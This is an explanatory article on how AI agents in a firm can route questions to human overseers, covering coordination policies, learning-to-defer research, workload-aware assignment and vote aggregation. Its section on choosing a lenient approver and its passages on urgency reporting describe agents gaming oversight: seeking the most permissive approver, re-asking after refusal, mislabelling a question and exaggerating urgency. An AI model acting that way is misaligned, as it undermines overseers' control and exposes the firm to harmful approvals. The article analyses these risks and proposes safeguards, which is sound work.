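Such scores may still work well despite this result. Wang and colleagues generated random sets of three tasks similar to these and found that the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of 3,942 cases. It changed the best decision in only 0.8%, so a firm that already ranks its requests sensibly would seldom notice the effect.

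### Putting a price on shared attention

As with the restless bandit problem, an exact solution is practical only when there are few tasks. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which evaluates tasks individually and in pairs.

For any two tasks *i* and *j*, they calculate the lowest expected cost when both share one person, and subtract what each would cost with a person of its own. The difference is the price the two tasks impose on each other by sharing. It has a simple form if neither agent has any work left and neither can find its answer by searching:

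price = min(w_i, w_j) ÷ a

The manager should answer the more urgent question first, so the less urgent task waits an extra 1 ÷ *a* periods on average, where *a* is the fraction of periods in which the manager is available. If the delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period and the manager is available half the time, the task with the lower penalty waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 1 × 2 = 2.

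The policy then works as follows:

1. Calculate the cost of each task alone and the price for each pair. With 12 tasks there are 66 pairs.
2. Estimate the future cost of any situation by adding up the single-task costs and the prices of all pairs that are still open.
3. In each period, compare the possible plans, which specify who asks, whose question the person answers, and which agents search or work. For each plan, add the cost of this period to the expected estimate for the situation that would follow. Choose the cheapest.
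4. See what happened, and repeat.

The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack their requirement. Any answer in the three-task example leaves at most two such tasks, so the policy gets that example right.

Looking at agents in pairs can miss a bottleneck that arises only in a larger group. Suppose 12 equally urgent agents each have nine units of work left, all need an answer that only the manager can give, and the manager is always available. The manager could answer any two of them long before their work runs out, so every price starts at zero, and the estimate gives no reason to begin answering now. But the manager doesn't have time to answer all 12 within nine periods. A version of the policy that put off questions when plans looked equally good would incur a cost of 163, when the lowest possible cost is 114. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having the person answer a question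 whenever plans are tied.

### How close the policy comes to the optimum

When no remaining search can succeed, the policy's cost is guaranteed to be at most twice the optimum, however urgent the tasks are and however rarely the person is available. The proof uses two lower bounds on the cost of any plan. The first holds because no plan can finish the tasks before the agents have done their work, and the second because none can finish them before the person has answered every question. The policy's cost is at most the sum of these bounds, and the optimum is at least the larger of them. If searches can still succeed, there is no general guarantee of this kind. Checking a particular set of tasks is possible, but it takes about as much computation as solving the problem exactly.

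In practice, the policy did much better than the guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, varying the amount of other work, the availability of the person, and the cost and success rate of searches. On average, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum, and 1.87% more in the worst case. They also compared it with three standard rules:

- Always asking, with the most urgent question first, cost enough that the new policy saved 18% on average.
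- Asking in random order left a saving of 31%.
- Having each agent finish its other work, search once and ask only if that failed left a saving of 29%.

Only a small part of these savings comes from coordination between agents. On average, the full policy had only a 1.1% lower cost than a version without the pair prices, which weighs searching against asking for each task but ignores the delay to the others. In one case, however, the version without prices cost 21% more than the optimum. In a separate set of simulations, the saving from adding prices rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A firm that supervises a few agents could therefore get most of the benefit by teaching each of them when a search is worthwhile.

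### A test with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out the work. Each agent, running on gpt-6.1-sol, had to pick, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit it hadn't been given. It also had to extract the current quotes from a list that included outdated ones and drafts, and then calculate the total cost of each offer. A search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one of them contained the binding time limit, and the others were decoys such as superseded requirements or a supplier's own recommendation. A script played the human and always gave the correct limit.

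The agents worked in groups of four, with ten groups in each of four settings. The mean costs were:

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without pair prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 1 period in 4 | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 1 period in 4 | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

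The bottom row shows the effect of the pair prices. A search there has a 24% chance of success, and success saves a single agent 4.5 (0.5 for the answer and 4 for the expected wait). The expected benefit is therefore 1.08, less than the search's cost of 1.5, so an agent that considers only its own task never searches. If a second agent is waiting for an answer that only the person can give, and neither agent has other work left, a successful search also saves the second agent four periods of waiting. This raises the expected benefit to about 2.04, which exceeds the cost. In the experiment, agents using the policy made 3.6 searches and sent 3.0 questions per group, while those using the version without prices made no searches and sent four questions.

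The average saving in that setting was 11.2%, but ten groups are too few to establish it on their own because the saving varied so much between them (a standard deviation of 27 percentage points). A simulation of 5,000 groups provides better evidence, with a saving of 9.4%. The experiment shows that language-model agents can carry out such a policy. They made no errors in any step, recognised all 91 successful searches, and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the binding limit. Real records may be harder to judge, because the researchers wrote these documents so that each had a clear status and issuer.

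### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that every answer is correct, whether it comes from a person or from the records. Scerri and colleagues made the same assumption about their users' replies. For the pairwise policy, errors in the records are the greater concern, because the policy relies on the records most when people are scarce. If one in ten of the requirements that agents found were out of date, and acting on an outdated one did as much damage as 25 periods of delay, the search with an expected benefit of 2.04 would yield only 1.44, too little to justify searching. The model also leaves out the option of acting on a guess and repairing the result later, which is often the most efficient choice for work that is easy to undo.

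The controller also needs the probabilities as input. Wang and colleagues gave it wrong ones in 144 of the four-task cases, for example by halving the chance that the records contain the answer. The average cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, which is still low, but one case reached 10.3%. The policy did worst when it underestimated how often the person was available. The version without prices then did better, because the full policy set too high a price on the person's attention. A firm could estimate availability from past response times, but the estimate would be too high on a day when the lawyer is in court.

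Without a central controller, agents can coordinate badly even when they have good information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested agents that chose between resources without seeing one another's choices. When all nine remaining agents received the same accurate record of a success at one resource, they completed more jobs but crowded onto that resource and left capacity idle elsewhere. Similarly, if all 12 agents learned that the lawyer had just become free, they might all ask at once. A firm whose agents come from several suppliers may be unable to put them under one controller. It could instead announce a current price for each overseer's attention and let each agent decide for itself whether its question is worth that price. Wang and colleagues found that rankings based on this kind of shared price can be useful, although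 they aren't optimal.

The controller also needs agents to report their urgency honestly. Suppose two blocked agents have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. If the less urgent agent reports a cost of 5, it gets its answer two periods sooner on average, which saves it 2 and costs the other agent 8. As Mirsky and colleagues note, some mechanisms make truthful reporting the best strategy, provided their assumptions hold. One such mechanism charges each agent for the delay it causes others. The less urgent agent would then have no reason to exaggerate, because going first would save it 2 but incur a charge of 8. The urgent agent would still benefit from going first, since it would save 8 and pay only 2.

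Some evidence suggests that language-model agents respond to such incentives. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents report preferences under several procedures for matching participants with one another. Agents mostly told the truth under two procedures that give no advantage to lying. Under two others that can reward lying, some agents misreported their preferences and got better matches while leaving others worse off, and some ended up worse off themselves. The charges would also have to matter to the agent, and an agent trained only to finish its own task quickly has no reason to avoid a fee that comes out of the firm's budget.

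Finally, the model of Wang and colleagues has one human, who is available at random and answers one question at a time. People more often check in for a while and deal with several questions together. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calm Agent* that individually reasonable requests may arrive together, and that grouping them reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent decision. They regard coordinating such requests as an open problem. Wang and colleagues' model can't represent the benefit of grouping, because it counts as many interruptions for five questions sent together as for five sent on different days. It also treats every question as separate, even if four agents need the same ruling.

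The 12-agent firm could run a separate controller for each overseer if every question clearly belonged to one of them. But if either the security engineer or the purchasing manager could answer a question about a supplier, the controller would have to weigh the engineer's better judgement against the manager's shorter queue, and the model has no term for the likely quality of a particular person's answer.

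## Sending each question to the person best placed to answer it

A quick answer from the wrong person can cost far more than a slow answer from the right one. Suppose wrongly approving the overseas analytics service would cost the firm $10,000, and the purchasing manager misjudges such services 25% of the time, compared with 5% for the security engineer. Sending the question to the engineer then reduces the expected loss by $2,000, which would justify a long wait.

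Machine-learning researchers study how to choose whom to ask under the name "learning to defer". A system defers when it lets a particular person decide a case instead of deciding it itself. It learns from past cases when each person tends to be right, and uses this to decide whether to ask and whom. The researchers call these people experts, though many of their experiments use software instead of people.

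### Comparing expected costs

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest a cost for each expert that combines errors with a fee for asking. The expected cost of each option is then

expected cost = chance of error × cost of an error + fee

and the system picks the cheapest option. Say the agent would misjudge the analytics service 30% of the time if it decided alone, and that a few minutes of attention cost $5 from the manager and $8 from the engineer. The expected costs are $3,000 for deciding alone, $2,505 for asking the manager and $508 for asking the engineer. For a $10 mug, a 30% chance of error costs only $3, which is less than either fee, so the agent should just order it.

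Choosing whom to ask is easy once the firm knows each person's chance of error on each kind of question. Most of the research is about learning those chances from records.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied a system with one expert. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that prediction or defer to the expert. If all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. To learn when to defer, the system needs past cases with both the expert's decision and the right answer. Training doesn't require knowing how the expert decides, which is useful because the expert may have information that the system lacks.

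The obvious way to train such a system is to minimise its number of errors, but the usual training methods can't do this. They make many tiny adjustments to a model, each in the direction that lowers its loss, the number that measures how badly it is doing. A tiny adjustment usually changes no decision, so the number of errors stays the same and gives no hint of which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a substitute that changes smoothly. The model divides a total of 100% among the possible answers and one further option, "defer". For each past case, the loss is

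loss = −log(share of the right answer) − [expert was right] × log(share of "defer")

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for favouring the right answer, and the second for favouring deferral in cases that the expert got right.

A substitute loss is consistent if minimising it completely, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, leads to the same decisions as minimising the loss it replaces. Suppose that for a certain kind of purchase the right answer is "approve" 70% of the time and "refuse" 30%, and the engineer is right 90% of the time. The substitute loss is lowest when the shares for "approve", "refuse" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 90, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system asks the engineer, who is more likely to be right than the system would be with either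 answer.

One could also train the classifier alone, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The expert judges one group of cases perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to handle all the cases. A classifier trained alone is fitted to all of them and does badly on both that group and the rest. If it is trained together with the rejector, the rejector can send the first group to the expert and the classifier can be fitted to the rest.

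### From one expert to several

With several people, the system also has to decide whom to ask. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, gave the model one "defer" option per person and added a term to the loss for each person who was right. They proved that this loss is consistent, but it has a weakness when a firm wants to know how reliable each person is. The model's estimate for a person is

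estimated chance of being right = person's share ÷ (1 − total share of all the people)

If three overseers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, their ideal shares are 27%, 24% and 18%, and the formula correctly recovers their accuracies from those shares. If the model gives the third person 25% instead of 18% and the other two shares stay the same, the estimate for the first rises from 90% to 116%. The first two stay in the same order, so the system may still pick the right person, but it can't calculate a meaningful expected cost from a probability of 116%.

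Verma and colleagues also proved that a second loss is consistent. This loss in effect trains a separate yes-or-no predictor for each person. The predictors' estimates always lie between 0% and 100%, and an error about one person doesn't spread to the others. In experiments on galaxy images, skin lesions and hate speech, they found trade-offs between the two losses.

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data and unrestricted models. Mao and colleagues proved stronger results that apply when training has not quite minimised the substitute loss. These results limit how far a system's decisions can be from the best that its type of model can achieve. For several common losses, the limit is proportional to the number of experts plus one, so it is twice as loose for three experts as for one.

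Extra experts can also hurt in practice. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports that the classifier learns badly when there are several experts, because it is also being trained to pick which experts to trust. The three overseers above would together take 70% of the shares, leaving 30% for the answers. Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that consistent losses can also suppress rare specialists, such as a lawyer who is excellent on licences but whom agents ask about them only once a week. They propose estimating the right answer and the experts' reliability separately.

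### When the best person has no time

All these methods choose a person for one question at a time, so nothing prevents them from choosing the same person for all of them. Imagine that six questions are waiting and each overseer has eight minutes before a meeting, enough for two answers. These are their chances of being right:

| Question | Security engineer | Purchasing manager | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
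| Access rights for a new tool | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Country where customer data is stored | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Encryption of stored records | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Supplier's security record | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Price of an annual plan | 60% | 95% | 65% |
| Liability clause | 50% | 60% | 95% |

If each question goes to the best person for it, the engineer gets the first four, or 16 minutes of work, and the other two overseers get one each. The firm could then expect 0.40 mistakes, but the engineer has time for only two of the four questions.

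A simple fix is to go down the list and use the next-best person once someone has two questions. The engineer then takes the first two questions, the lawyer takes encryption and the manager takes the security record. Expected mistakes rise to 0.85. It is better to assign all six questions together. The engineer then takes encryption and the security record, the manager takes access rights and the lawyer takes the country of storage, while price and liability stay where they were. This lowers expected mistakes to 0.55, compared with 1.45 if the firm gave each person two questions at random.

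The joint assignment reserves the engineer for questions where the available substitutes are weakest. The engineer is the best judge of where customer data may be stored, but the lawyer is nearly as good, so sending the engineer that question would waste one of the engineer's few slots.

A firm can get the same result while assigning questions one at a time if it subtracts a penalty from the engineer's accuracy. With a penalty of 12 percentage points, the access question moves to the manager and the storage question to the lawyer. But with 8 points the engineer still gets three questions, and with 16 the manager gets three. The right penalty also changes with every batch and every absence, so a firm that fixes it in advance will often overload someone.

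### Assigning fraud alerts

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that makes such joint assignments for teams of fraud reviewers. It accounts for reviewers' limited time and needs only one reviewer's verdict on each past case, which is all most companies have. Earlier methods generally assumed that every reviewer had judged every case.

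The system works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that a given reviewer would judge the application correctly. One model covers the whole team and takes the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can learn from everyone's records what makes a case hard and still allow for individual differences.
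3. A solver assigns the whole batch, giving each case to one reviewer or to the classifier. It maximises the expected number of correct decisions while respecting each reviewer's capacity for that batch.

Only the third step uses capacities, so a manager can change them when someone is ill without retraining anything. Finding the best assignment can take a very long time for large batches, but in these tests running the solver for more than 60 seconds did not significantly improve the results. Alves and colleagues gave more serious errors more weight when training both models, because missing fraud is worse than raising a false alarm.

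They trained the classifier separately from the rest, unlike Mozannar and Sontag. A classifier that has learned to leave certain cases to people will be worst at those cases, which is dangerous if those people are unavailable. The same applies to an agent that has never learned to judge contract terms because a lawyer always judged them.

The test data were a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications for review. Alves and colleagues simulated teams of nine reviewers whose errors depended on each application's features, and gave the system about 2,900 past verdicts from each reviewer. In the test, the nine reviewers and the classifier handled roughly equal numbers of alerts. The six scenarios differed in how many legitimate applications the alert model flagged and in the cost of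 a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. Each scenario had 25 variations in training data and capacities.

The comparison methods were refusing every flagged application, leaving everything to the classifier, assigning alerts at random, and the second method of Verma and colleagues, with a separate model per reviewer and overflow to the next-best person. The average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1, was:

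| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Refuse all | Classifier only | Random | Separate models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
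| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. Averaged over the rows above, the cost is about 9% lower than with separate models, 13% lower than with random assignment and 25% lower than with the classifier alone. Separate models with overflow did no better than random assignment in three of the six scenarios, so estimating people's skill doesn't always reduce the cost.

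DeCCaF was no better than random in the first scenario. When false alarms carried the smallest penalty, neither method could predict which reviewers would be right, and any saving probably came from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier. DeCCaF also differs from the separate models in both pooling the reviewers' records and assigning the batch jointly. Alves and colleagues credit the pooling, but the worked example above suggests joint assignment could account for much of the gain. The simulation did not include reviewers getting tired or learning.

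### Missing verdicts and balanced workloads

In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) fill in missing verdicts by estimating what each person would have said. They train the system on the real and estimated verdicts together, then repeat both steps with the improved models. In an image test with two simulated experts, they deleted 70% of the verdicts. The system's score, which averages accuracy over different divisions of work between people and classifier, fell from 75.4 to 71.2. The score of a method that avoided experts whose verdicts were missing fell to 67.7.

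They also let the designer set a minimum and maximum share of cases for each person. They had tried to balance workloads with fees, but found that this took many attempts and sometimes failed. In a test on medical images with three experts, one of them 99% accurate, the system sent 46% of cases to that expert when workloads had no limits. Spreading the human work evenly reduced overall accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. With only the two weaker experts, balancing reduced accuracy by 0.4 points. On another dataset it raised accuracy, because the expert who did best in training did less well on new cases. A firm may well accept a one-point loss in accuracy to avoid depending on one person.

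### Asking several people, and choosing what to show them

*Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the best *k* experts, for questions where one opinion isn't enough. It adds up the expected costs of everyone asked, so the best group is the *k* people with the lowest individual costs. A second model chooses *k* for each question.

In a test on house prices, this adaptive version consulted an average of 4.8 of the six available predictors and had almost the same error as consulting all six, at 78% of the cost. But that error was calculated from only the best answer, and in practice nobody knows in advance which answer that is. When the error was calculated from the average of the answers, asking too many predictors could increase it, and choosing *k* for each question helped more.

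Ranking people individually also doesn't account for whether they make the same mistakes. If the engineer's deputy learned everything from the engineer, the two may miss the same problems, and a less accurate lawyer could give a better second opinion.

A person's accuracy also depends on the information they have. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) has the system choose an expert and a source of information together. For each expert, the system finds the most worthwhile source, or none if no source is worth retrieving, and then compares the experts. Suppose the lawyer is wrong about a contract 20% of the time, but only 5% after reading the supplier's past contracts, and the system adds a penalty of 4 percentage points for retrieving them. The lawyer's total falls from 20 to 9, so the system chooses the lawyer over an engineer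 who is wrong 12% of the time and gains nothing from the contracts.

The same work shows that a plausible substitute loss can be inconsistent. Training the two choices by multiplying their losses can penalise an expert for a bad source that nobody would use. In one example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first expert without advice, but one version of the multiplied loss gives the experts scores of 0.60 and 0.40, so the system picks the second. The paper's own method avoids this problem and had the lowest average loss at every fee tested in two sets of experiments.

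### Choosing among teachers

An agent can also ask questions to learn what people want, and then decide later cases itself. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman et al., 2023) models a learner that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking one of several teachers which of two outcomes is better. The teachers differ in how reliable they are and how much they cost to ask. The learner can't observe how valuable its own actions were, so it has to learn this from the teachers. In simulations of paper recommendation and COVID-19 vaccine testing, a learner that chose both when to ask and whom to ask did better than the alternatives.

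The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. Their model gives a teacher's chance of naming the better outcome as

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−reliability × difference in value))

A teacher with a reliability of 5 picks the better outcome more than 99% of the time, whether the difference in value is 1 or 2. A teacher with a reliability of 1 picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Once the learner has established which outcome is better, it can therefore estimate the size of the difference better from many answers by the less reliable teacher, if that teacher's reliability is known. For a single approval, the firm should still ask the person most likely to be right.

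The model assumes that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they express it. A purchasing manager who cares about price and a lawyer who cares about liability want different things, so a learner using this model could mistake one person's priorities for errors.

### Too few records about each person

The most practical objection is that firms know too little about their overseers. To distinguish someone who is right 90% of the time from someone who is right 85% of the time, a firm needs about 680 checked answers from each of them on each kind of question, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. At eight requests an hour, that takes 85 hours if the firm checks every answer. If it checks one in 20, that takes 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

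Pooling records across the team, as Alves and colleagues did, reduces the number needed. *Learning to Defer to a Population* describes a system that adapts to a new person from a small set of their decisions. Both methods work best when the newcomer resembles people whose decisions the system has already learned from, and a firm's only lawyer probably doesn't.

People also change, and the system may not detect it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) points out that a system generally gets no information about the errors that people it didn't ask would have made. A manager who makes two early mistakes about security may stop receiving such questions and so have no chance to show improvement. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for experts who come, go and change, where the system sees only the result of the option it chose.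 The paper proves a limit on the method's total excess loss that grows with the number of questions to the power of two-thirds. The guaranteed average excess per question therefore halves only when the number of questions grows eightfold, and some experts may have left by then.

Alves and colleagues suggest regularly assigning some cases at random to get an unbiased estimate of everyone's current skill. In the six-question example, random assignment causes 0.15 more mistakes per question than the best assignment. Using it for 5% of questions would therefore raise total mistakes by about 8%, a modest increase given that it would show whether the records are out of date.

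### Wearing out the best person

A system that respects each person's capacity may still give the best overseer the hardest questions all day. Alves and colleagues warn that this person's error rate will rise while colleagues with easy cases look better than they are, which is unfair if the employer uses error rates to judge performance. Nguyen and colleagues add that the most accurate radiologist gets more work for the same pay, and cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. One case can't show that the workload caused the error. But if accuracy does fall with load, someone chosen for their past accuracy will be less accurate after a long run of questions than their record suggests.

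Besides capping the engineer's load, a firm can send some of the easier security questions to the manager for practice, so that the engineer isn't the only person who can answer them. This leads to a few more mistakes now.

### Choosing a lenient approver

The methods above assume that the system choosing the overseer wants a correct answer. An agent with a purchase to complete may simply want a yes. Suppose 100 proposed purchases include 20 harmful ones:

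| | Sound purchases approved | Harmful purchases approved | Correct decisions | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 94% | 78% |
| Purchasing manager | 79 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 85% | 93% |

An agent whose training rewards it for completed purchases will learn to ask the manager, because requests to the manager succeed more often. It can learn this without intending to deceive anyone.

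Rewarding correct decisions instead helps only if the firm finds out which decisions were wrong. Staff complain quickly when an overseer refuses a sound purchase, but a harmful contract can go unnoticed for years. If the firm discovers only the mistaken refusals, it will record four mistakes by the engineer and one by the manager, and a learning-to-defer system trained on these records will also favour the manager.

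Another risk is that an agent refused by one person can ask someone else. If each of three overseers would wrongly approve a harmful purchase 10% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that asks them in turn will get approval about 27% of the time. The second person should therefore at least see the first person's refusal.

The simplest protection is to have separate software choose the overseer, and to train that software on a random sample of decisions, including approvals, that someone has checked carefully. But the agent still writes the request, and could describe a question about customer data as one about price. In related work, *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, showed that small, deliberate changes to the input can send cases to the wrong expert or overload one expert. Formal rules on what each person may approve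 would limit the damage, because the manager couldn't approve a data transfer however the agent described it.

### From classification to long tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification and similar prediction tasks, in which each case is separate and the researchers know the right answer. But an agent negotiating a contract for two weeks asks questions that depend on one another. A lawyer may reply with a question or propose another supplier, and the reply changes what the agent does and asks next. Months later, it may be impossible to tell which answer led to a bad contract. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) applies deferral to questions about a text, which is somewhat closer to office work, but its system chooses among models rather than people.

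The consistency proofs and the 8.4% saving are therefore weak evidence about such tasks. Joint assignment transfers better to them because it needs only rough estimates of who is good at what, which a manager could supply without machine learning. Alves and colleagues didn't compare their system with a list of this kind, so it is unclear how much a firm would gain by replacing one.

Approval prompts resemble the experiments most closely because their answers are yes or no. Software can log every answer, and an auditor can check a sample later. A firm could use the checked answers to learn who judges which purchases well. For open-ended questions, it could keep a written list of contacts until it has better evidence.

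## Combining judgements when disagreement is error

Even the best person for a question is sometimes wrong, so for an expensive or irreversible decision the firm may want several opinions. It then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's judgements into one decision. The rules below assume that the question has a correct answer, such as whether a supplier encrypts stored records, and that people who disagree are making errors. (When people want different things, the firm needs other rules.)

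People often err for reasons that have little to do with the question, such as skipping a line, forgetting a policy or being hungry. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), clinicians graded how urgently patients monitored at home needed attention. When they graded some of their own cases again, they gave the same answer only 75.8% of the time on average, and one doctor did so only 55% of the time. Two different clinicians agreed on 59.7% of cases. Some of the disagreement between people therefore comes from each person's own inconsistency, and a colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same case.

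### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 when a majority vote removes such errors. His theorem has three conditions:

- One of two answers is correct.
- Everyone has the same chance of being right, and it is above 50%.
- Votes are independent, so one person's error makes nobody else's more likely.

The majority's accuracy then rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. With three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such reviewers, the majority is right in 94.2%. Accuracy rises much more slowly with weaker reviewers. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right in 64.8% of cases, and it takes about 40 reviewers to reach 90%.

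The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) accepts that larger groups can be more reliable but rejects the claim that very large groups are almost certain to be right, because voters share evidence that is sometimes misleading. It adds that a larger group can do worse if the new members are less competent. The 12-agent firm has only three overseers, with different skills, so both problems affect it.

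### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose that on security questions the engineer is right 90% of the time, and the purchasing manager and the lawyer 60% each. Their majority is right in these cases:

| Who is right | Chance |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4% |
| The engineer and one colleague | 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2% |
| Both colleagues but not the engineer | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% |
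| Total | 79.2% |

The firm would do better to ask the engineer alone. The two colleagues correct the engineer in 3.6% of cases, but in 14.4% they outvote the engineer and are wrong.

The firm can repair the vote by weighting each answer by how much evidence it provides. Suppose a purchase is equally likely to be sound or harmful before anyone answers. An approval from someone who is right with probability *p* is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as likely if the purchase is sound as if it is harmful. This factor is 9 for the engineer and 1.5 for each colleague. Each approval multiplies the odds that the purchase is sound by that person's factor, and each refusal divides the odds by it. If the engineer refuses and both colleagues approve, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or 1 to 4, so the firm should refuse.

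Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a vote with weights:

weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The engineer's weight is 2.20 and each colleague's is 0.41, so six such colleagues would be needed to outvote the engineer. The weighted vote of these three is right 90% of the time, because it always follows the engineer. If each colleague were right 80% of the time, each would have a weight of 1.39, and together they could overrule the engineer. The vote would then be right 92.8% of the time.

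Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors if votes are independent and the voters' accuracies are known. This is because, for every possible pattern of votes, the rule chooses the more likely answer given that pattern.

The firm has to estimate the accuracies, and short records can give absurd weights. A new lawyer who has been right five times out of five would get an infinite weight and overrule everyone. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the share of right answers minus one half. This weight can't exceed 0.5, but it makes less use of an outstanding expert. They also describe a Bayesian rule, which starts from an assumption about how accurate people tend to be. If every accuracy seems equally plausible at first, five right answers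 out of five count as six out of seven, and the lawyer's weight is 1.79.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Often the firm has plenty of past votes but nobody has checked which were right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where several observers may record the same detail differently and the truth is unavailable. Their method works out the answers and the error rates together:

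1. Make a first estimate of each true answer, for example from the share of people who gave it.
2. Treat those estimates as the truth, and calculate how often each person was right.
3. Use these accuracies to estimate the true answers again, giving reliable people more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full method estimates how often each person makes each kind of error, such as approving something harmful or refusing something sound, and how common each true answer is. The example below gives each person a single accuracy and assumes that sound and harmful requests are equally common. The lawyer was away for the last request, so the vote on it was tied.

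| Request | Engineer | Manager | Lawyer | First estimate that it is sound | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | 100% | 94% |
| 2 | refuse | approve | refuse | 33% | 18% |
| 3 | approve | approve | refuse | 67% | 66% |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | refuse | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | approve | refuse | approve | 67% | 82% |
| 6 | refuse | approve | – | 50% | 37% |

By the first estimates, the engineer's six answers have chances of 1, ⅔, ⅔, 1, ⅔ and ½ of being right, which average 75%. The same calculation gives 64% for the manager and 73% for the lawyer. For request 6, the engineer's refusal divides the odds that the request is sound by 3, while the manager's approval multiplies them by 1.77. The chance that it is sound therefore falls to 37%, and a second round lowers it to 23%.

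Six requests are far too few, though. In the third round, the manager's estimated accuracy drops below 50%, so the method starts counting the manager's approvals as evidence for refusing. *AGORA* (2026), which combines the ratings of several AI judges, reports that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items as its own to reach the same accuracy, even when both methods' assumptions hold.

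A worse failure occurs when most reviewers share a bias, and more data cannot fix it. Suppose the manager and the lawyer both assume that someone else has checked where suppliers store data, so they approve every such request. The engineer checks and refuses the bad ones. Because the method uses only the votes, it counts the engineer's refusals as errors and gives the one careful reviewer less weight. The firm can guard against this by including some requests whose right answers it has established through a thorough investigation.

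### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Several votes are worth less than they seem if reviewers tend to be wrong about the same requests. Let *r* be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. The effective number of reviewers is then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five reviewers whose votes have a correlation of 0.3 count as 5 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.3, independent reviewers. The 2.2 is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the average vote. Even an unlimited number of such reviewers would count as only 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that one should calculate the variance factor separately for items with different true answers. Otherwise two accurate reviewers would seem highly correlated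 merely because they approve the same sound requests and refuse the same harmful ones.

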